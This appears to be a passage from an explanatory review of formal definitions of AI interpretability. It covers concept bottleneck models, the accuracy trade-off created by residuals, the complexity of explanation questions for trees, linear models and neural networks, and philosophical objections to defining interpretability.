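A designer can guarantee a condition by building it into the model's structure. To guarantee dependence, the designer has the model compute the concepts first and then compute the answer from them alone, as in a concept bottleneck model. To guarantee simplicity, the designer allows only functions that solve the equation, such as θ₁c + θ₀ for straight lines.

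Alignment is again harder to achieve. The proposed method uses pairs of objects ranked by the user to search for a direction in the model's representation along which the higher-ranked object always scores higher. The proof covers only the pairs used to find the direction, and only if their differences are linearly independent. Barbiero and colleagues compared dozens of existing methods and found none that built alignment into its structure.

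In the same comparison, linear models and decision trees meet none of the three conditions, because their inputs are only assumed to be concepts the user knows. That assumption is reasonable for income in the bank's scoring formula, but not for the pixels of a photograph.

### Testing language and vision-language models

To test alignment, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and checked whether three vision-language models ranked them correctly. The models disagreed with one another in most cases and often got the order wrong. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answers when the same two pictures swapped places.

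The researchers then repaired Moondream2's ranking without retraining it. They sorted a set of example pictures by redness, used the model's image encoder to match each test picture to the most similar example, and ranked the test pictures in the order of their matches. This ranked every pair correctly, so the encoder contained the necessary information. But the repair covered only one concept and required someone to supply correctly ordered examples.

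They tested how much the answers of Qwen2.5, a language model, depend on its written reasoning. The score was consistently above 0.8 on a scale from 0, where the answer depends only on the reasoning, to 1, where the answer does not depend on the reasoning at all. The score measures the effect of very small changes, so it does not show what would happen if someone rewrote the reasoning. The result is consistent with the earlier evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

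Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, did much better. It has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels and about 101,000 learned without them. The score fell below 0.1 when the researchers kept the most active labelled concepts, about 500 or 1.5% of them. But they left the unlabelled concepts out of the calculation, so the result does not show how far the complete model depends on concepts that people have named. Five hundred concepts are also too many to inspect for each word, and keeping only 16 made the model's predictions worse.

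Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models on simple stories. One was an ordinary opaque model. The other four used 623 concepts, and three of these also had a residual, which carries information from outside the concepts. The researchers measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for its next token, so lower is better.

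| Model | Residual | Perplexity | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | – | Lowest | 4.2 million |
| Concepts only | None | Over 10 times the opaque model's | 4.9 million |
| Unrestricted | May do anything | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | 9.8 million |
| Modelled on Steerling | Trained to avoid information about the concepts | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | 6.1 million |
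| Isolated | Cannot affect how the concept part learns | Best of the four with concepts | 6.0 million |

In all four, the next-token scores are linear in the concepts, which counts as simple for a user who can handle linear functions, but few people could follow a sum with 623 terms.

### Does the trade-off with accuracy disappear?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin also disputes, is "an artefact of model design". Its results don't fully support the claim in its abstract that the new language models match opaque ones. The residual closed most but not all of the gap, even though the best interpretable model had 43% more parameters than the opaque one.

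The theory itself implies a trade-off for any model that meets all three conditions. Measured by what each item reveals about the right answer,

information in the prediction ≤ information in the concepts ≤ information in the input

If texture helps to identify apples and is not among the concepts, a model that uses only the concepts has to do without that help. A residual r brings it back:

f(z) = F(c) + r(z)

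Here F is the interpretable part, c the concepts and z the full input. The residual r must satisfy two rules. *Isolation* means that r must not affect how F learns. F trains on its own errors and r learns what F missed, so switching off r leaves the same F that training without it would have produced. *Consistency* means that changing a concept has the same effect with or without r. If setting "round" to zero lowers F's score for "apple" by 0.5, it must also lower the full model's score by 0.5.

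Neither rule limits the size of the residual. Suppose F gives an object a score of 2 for "apple" because it is small and round, and r subtracts 3 because of its texture. The total is −1, so the model answers "not an apple". A user can predict that making the object less round would lower the score further, but she cannot tell from the concepts why the score is negative. Another object with the same concepts and a different texture could get the opposite answer, which would violate the dependence condition.

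The full model is therefore accurate but fails the dependence condition, while F alone meets the condition but is much less accurate. In the experiment, the isolated model with its residual switched off had a perplexity in the same range as the concept-only model. The design still improves on an unrestricted residual, since changing a concept had about two-thirds as much effect on the next token as in the concept-only model, compared with about a third when the residual was unrestricted.

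Guide Labs has evidence from larger models. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that representations became more disentangled and closer to human concepts as the models grew, over a thousandfold range of computing power. This is good evidence that designers can add named concepts to a capable language model, but it does not show that the named concepts are enough, because Steerling-8B also uses unlabelled ones.

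One of Barbiero's co-authors had described the problem differently a few months earlier. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) call the trade-off in such models "fundamental". They measure how often a model's answer stays the same when they switch off the part outside the concepts. The apple above would count against the model because its answer would change. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the outside part, and that penalising this reliance made the models more interpretable.

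They also show that a model may need the outside part even when its concepts contain all the necessary information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express this, since each concept would have to raise the score when alone and lower it when the other is present. A model limited to weighted sums must get the answer some other way, so the simplicity condition can itself make the outside part necessary.

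### How hard are questions about a model to answer?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a definition in which one class of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer that question for the first class. The definition does not mention concepts or users. The theory covers models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

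An invented bank shows what the questions are. It approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria: high income, low credit use and a long time at one address. An applicant who meets the first two gets a loan. We can then ask:

- *Minimum change*: how few criteria would have to change to reverse the decision? One, since losing either of the two would be enough.
- *Smallest sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? High income and low credit use, because the address then makes no difference.
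- *Counting*: if we know only that someone has a high income, how many of the four combinations of the other criteria lead to approval? Three.

Anyone can check all eight cases here, but 40 yes-or-no inputs give more than a trillion cases, so it matters whether a faster method exists. The table gives the results, including those for checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
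|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for the other entries, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For a linear model, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, then testing whether the top one is sufficient, then the top two, and so on. This method fails for a decision tree because an input's importance depends on the path.

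These results support the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees, and mostly support the view that they are harder to interpret than linear models. In these results, whether trees are more interpretable than linear models depends on which question is asked about the model. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under a further assumption and for networks with limited numerical precision, that the minimum change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in those with 6.

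The definition concerns how the work grows with model size, so it puts a linear model with three inputs in the same class as one with a thousand. A computer can handle either in an instant, but a person would need hours for the larger one. Replacing the input names with codes would not change a model's class either. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that their results concern worst cases and depend on the chosen questions.

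Later work addresses some of these limits. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) proposes a logical language for expressing many questions about a tree, so that researchers can study the difficulty of the whole language instead of a few chosen questions. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) looks for the features of trees, rule lists and similar models that make explanations hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines models that combine several trees. For any fixed number of trees, four of its five questions can be answered in time polynomial in the model's size, though the exponent can grow with the number of trees. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is already hard for one tree.

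### Explanations as minimal sufficient sets

An explanation can also be defined as a sufficient reason, which is a set of an input's features that guarantees the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Logicians have long studied minimal sufficient reasons under the name "prime implicants".

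Under this definition, an explanation holds in every case it covers, whereas LIME's surrogate may diverge from the model. For example, if "high income and low credit use" is a sufficient reason for an approval, the model would approve any applicant with both, whatever their address history.

A minimal reason is not always the smallest. Suppose a lender approves people who meet criteria A and B, and also those who meet C, D and E. An applicant who meets all five has two minimal reasons for approval, one with two criteria and one with three. To find a minimal reason, a program can start with all the features and go through them one at a time, removing each one if the rest are still sufficient. This is fast for a decision tree because each check is fast. Finding the smallest reason is harder because the program may have to compare many combinations.

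The guarantee can make explanations longer than people need, because it must hold whatever values the other features take. These include impossible combinations, such as an 18-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. A reason may have to include extra features just to rule out such cases. *Hard to Explain* (2024) therefore studies how difficult the questions are when they concern only inputs like those in the data.

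An explanation can be minimal without being meaningful or useful. A minimal sufficient reason for ResNet's label "great white shark" might be a list of thousands of pixels. A refused applicant may care more about what she could change than about a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal.

### Objections to the search for a definition

Some philosophers doubt that interpretability is the right thing to define. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property is a correct formal definition of it. A proof about prime implicants, for example, cannot show that prime implicants are what people mean by an explanation.

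Her second argument is that people usually want interpretability to achieve something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and they may be able to do that without interpreting the algorithm. She writes that treating interpretability as the goal "artificially constrains the solution space". For example, refusal rates for different groups can point to discrimination even if nobody understands how the model works.

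*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper from within the field, addresses this objection. It accepts that interpretability research has produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice, and recommends comparing such tools with methods that involve no interpretation.

Krishnan's argument works best when people can state their goal and test for it. The pneumonia researchers did not know they needed to check predictions for asthmatics until they read a rule about these patients.

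On a related view, how explainable a model needs to be depends on its purpose. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it could undermine efforts to make them work reliably in new settings and help clinicians make good decisions. The same network could therefore be too opaque for one hospital task and acceptable for another. Lipton similarly asks researchers who call a model interpretable to specify which definition they are using.

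Other researchers hold that explainability depends partly on the audience. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and maintains that only observation can show whether a recipient has understood. Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability and explainability "user-defined concepts". They also compare interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description. That comparison could be made formal, but it would not cover what they call explainability.

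Philosophical work on mechanistic interpretability also raises the question of whether there is one correct explanation to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the field as a kind of scientific realism because the field seeks the one true algorithm that a network carries out. But two different accounts can predict every answer of the same network. For example, a network that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on might check that at least one is on and then rule out the case where both are, or it might check whether either input is on without the other.

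Experiments on the network's inner variables may not settle the matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations can meet even strict causal criteria. These explanations may propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network's activations.

A pragmatist can accept several explanations of a model if each helps people predict or control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that pragmatism can become "an excuse for vagueness" if researchers succeed at easy tests and avoid asking whether their results generalise. It suggests judging a representation by which interventions' effects it lets people predict, and by what those interventions leave unchanged. This would give pragmatists a definite standard without requiring one true set of variables.

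### The user as a parameter

Barbiero and colleagues agree that interpretability depends on the audience but argue that it can still be formally defined. Their theory treats the user as a parameter, so a doctor's vocabulary can include medical terms that a patient's leaves out. They compare changing the conditions for interpretability to changing Euclid's postulates, which gives a different but equally consistent geometry. Once the conditions are fixed, researchers can use mathematics and measurement to determine how far a model meets them, without a user study. User studies are still needed to choose the conditions and to decide how to present the results.

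This answers the objection that a formal definition must ignore the audience. However, it replaces the single definition with a procedure for producing many. It also leaves the hardest part, finding out what helps a user, to psychology. A definition can take account of her vocabulary and still get this wrong. In the experiments on flat prices, for example, people could easily simulate a two-feature linear model, yet seeing its weights sometimes made them worse at noticing its mistakes.

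Someone also has to identify the user's concepts. In the experiments with small language models, an automatic pipeline extracted the 623 concepts, so the alignment tests did not compare the models with any particular person. Barbiero and colleagues' own test with red digits shows why automatic labels can be risky.

They leave open whether their three conditions are sufficient. The leaky model that told dogs from cats by small differences in its value for "fur" suggests that they are not. If the user treats fur as a yes-or-no matter, alignment requires only that animals with fur score higher than animals without it. The model's answer depends only on "fur", and its single cut-off is a simple rule. The model therefore meets all three conditions, but its explanation would make no sense to the user. Restricting the model's concept to yes or no would solve this problem.
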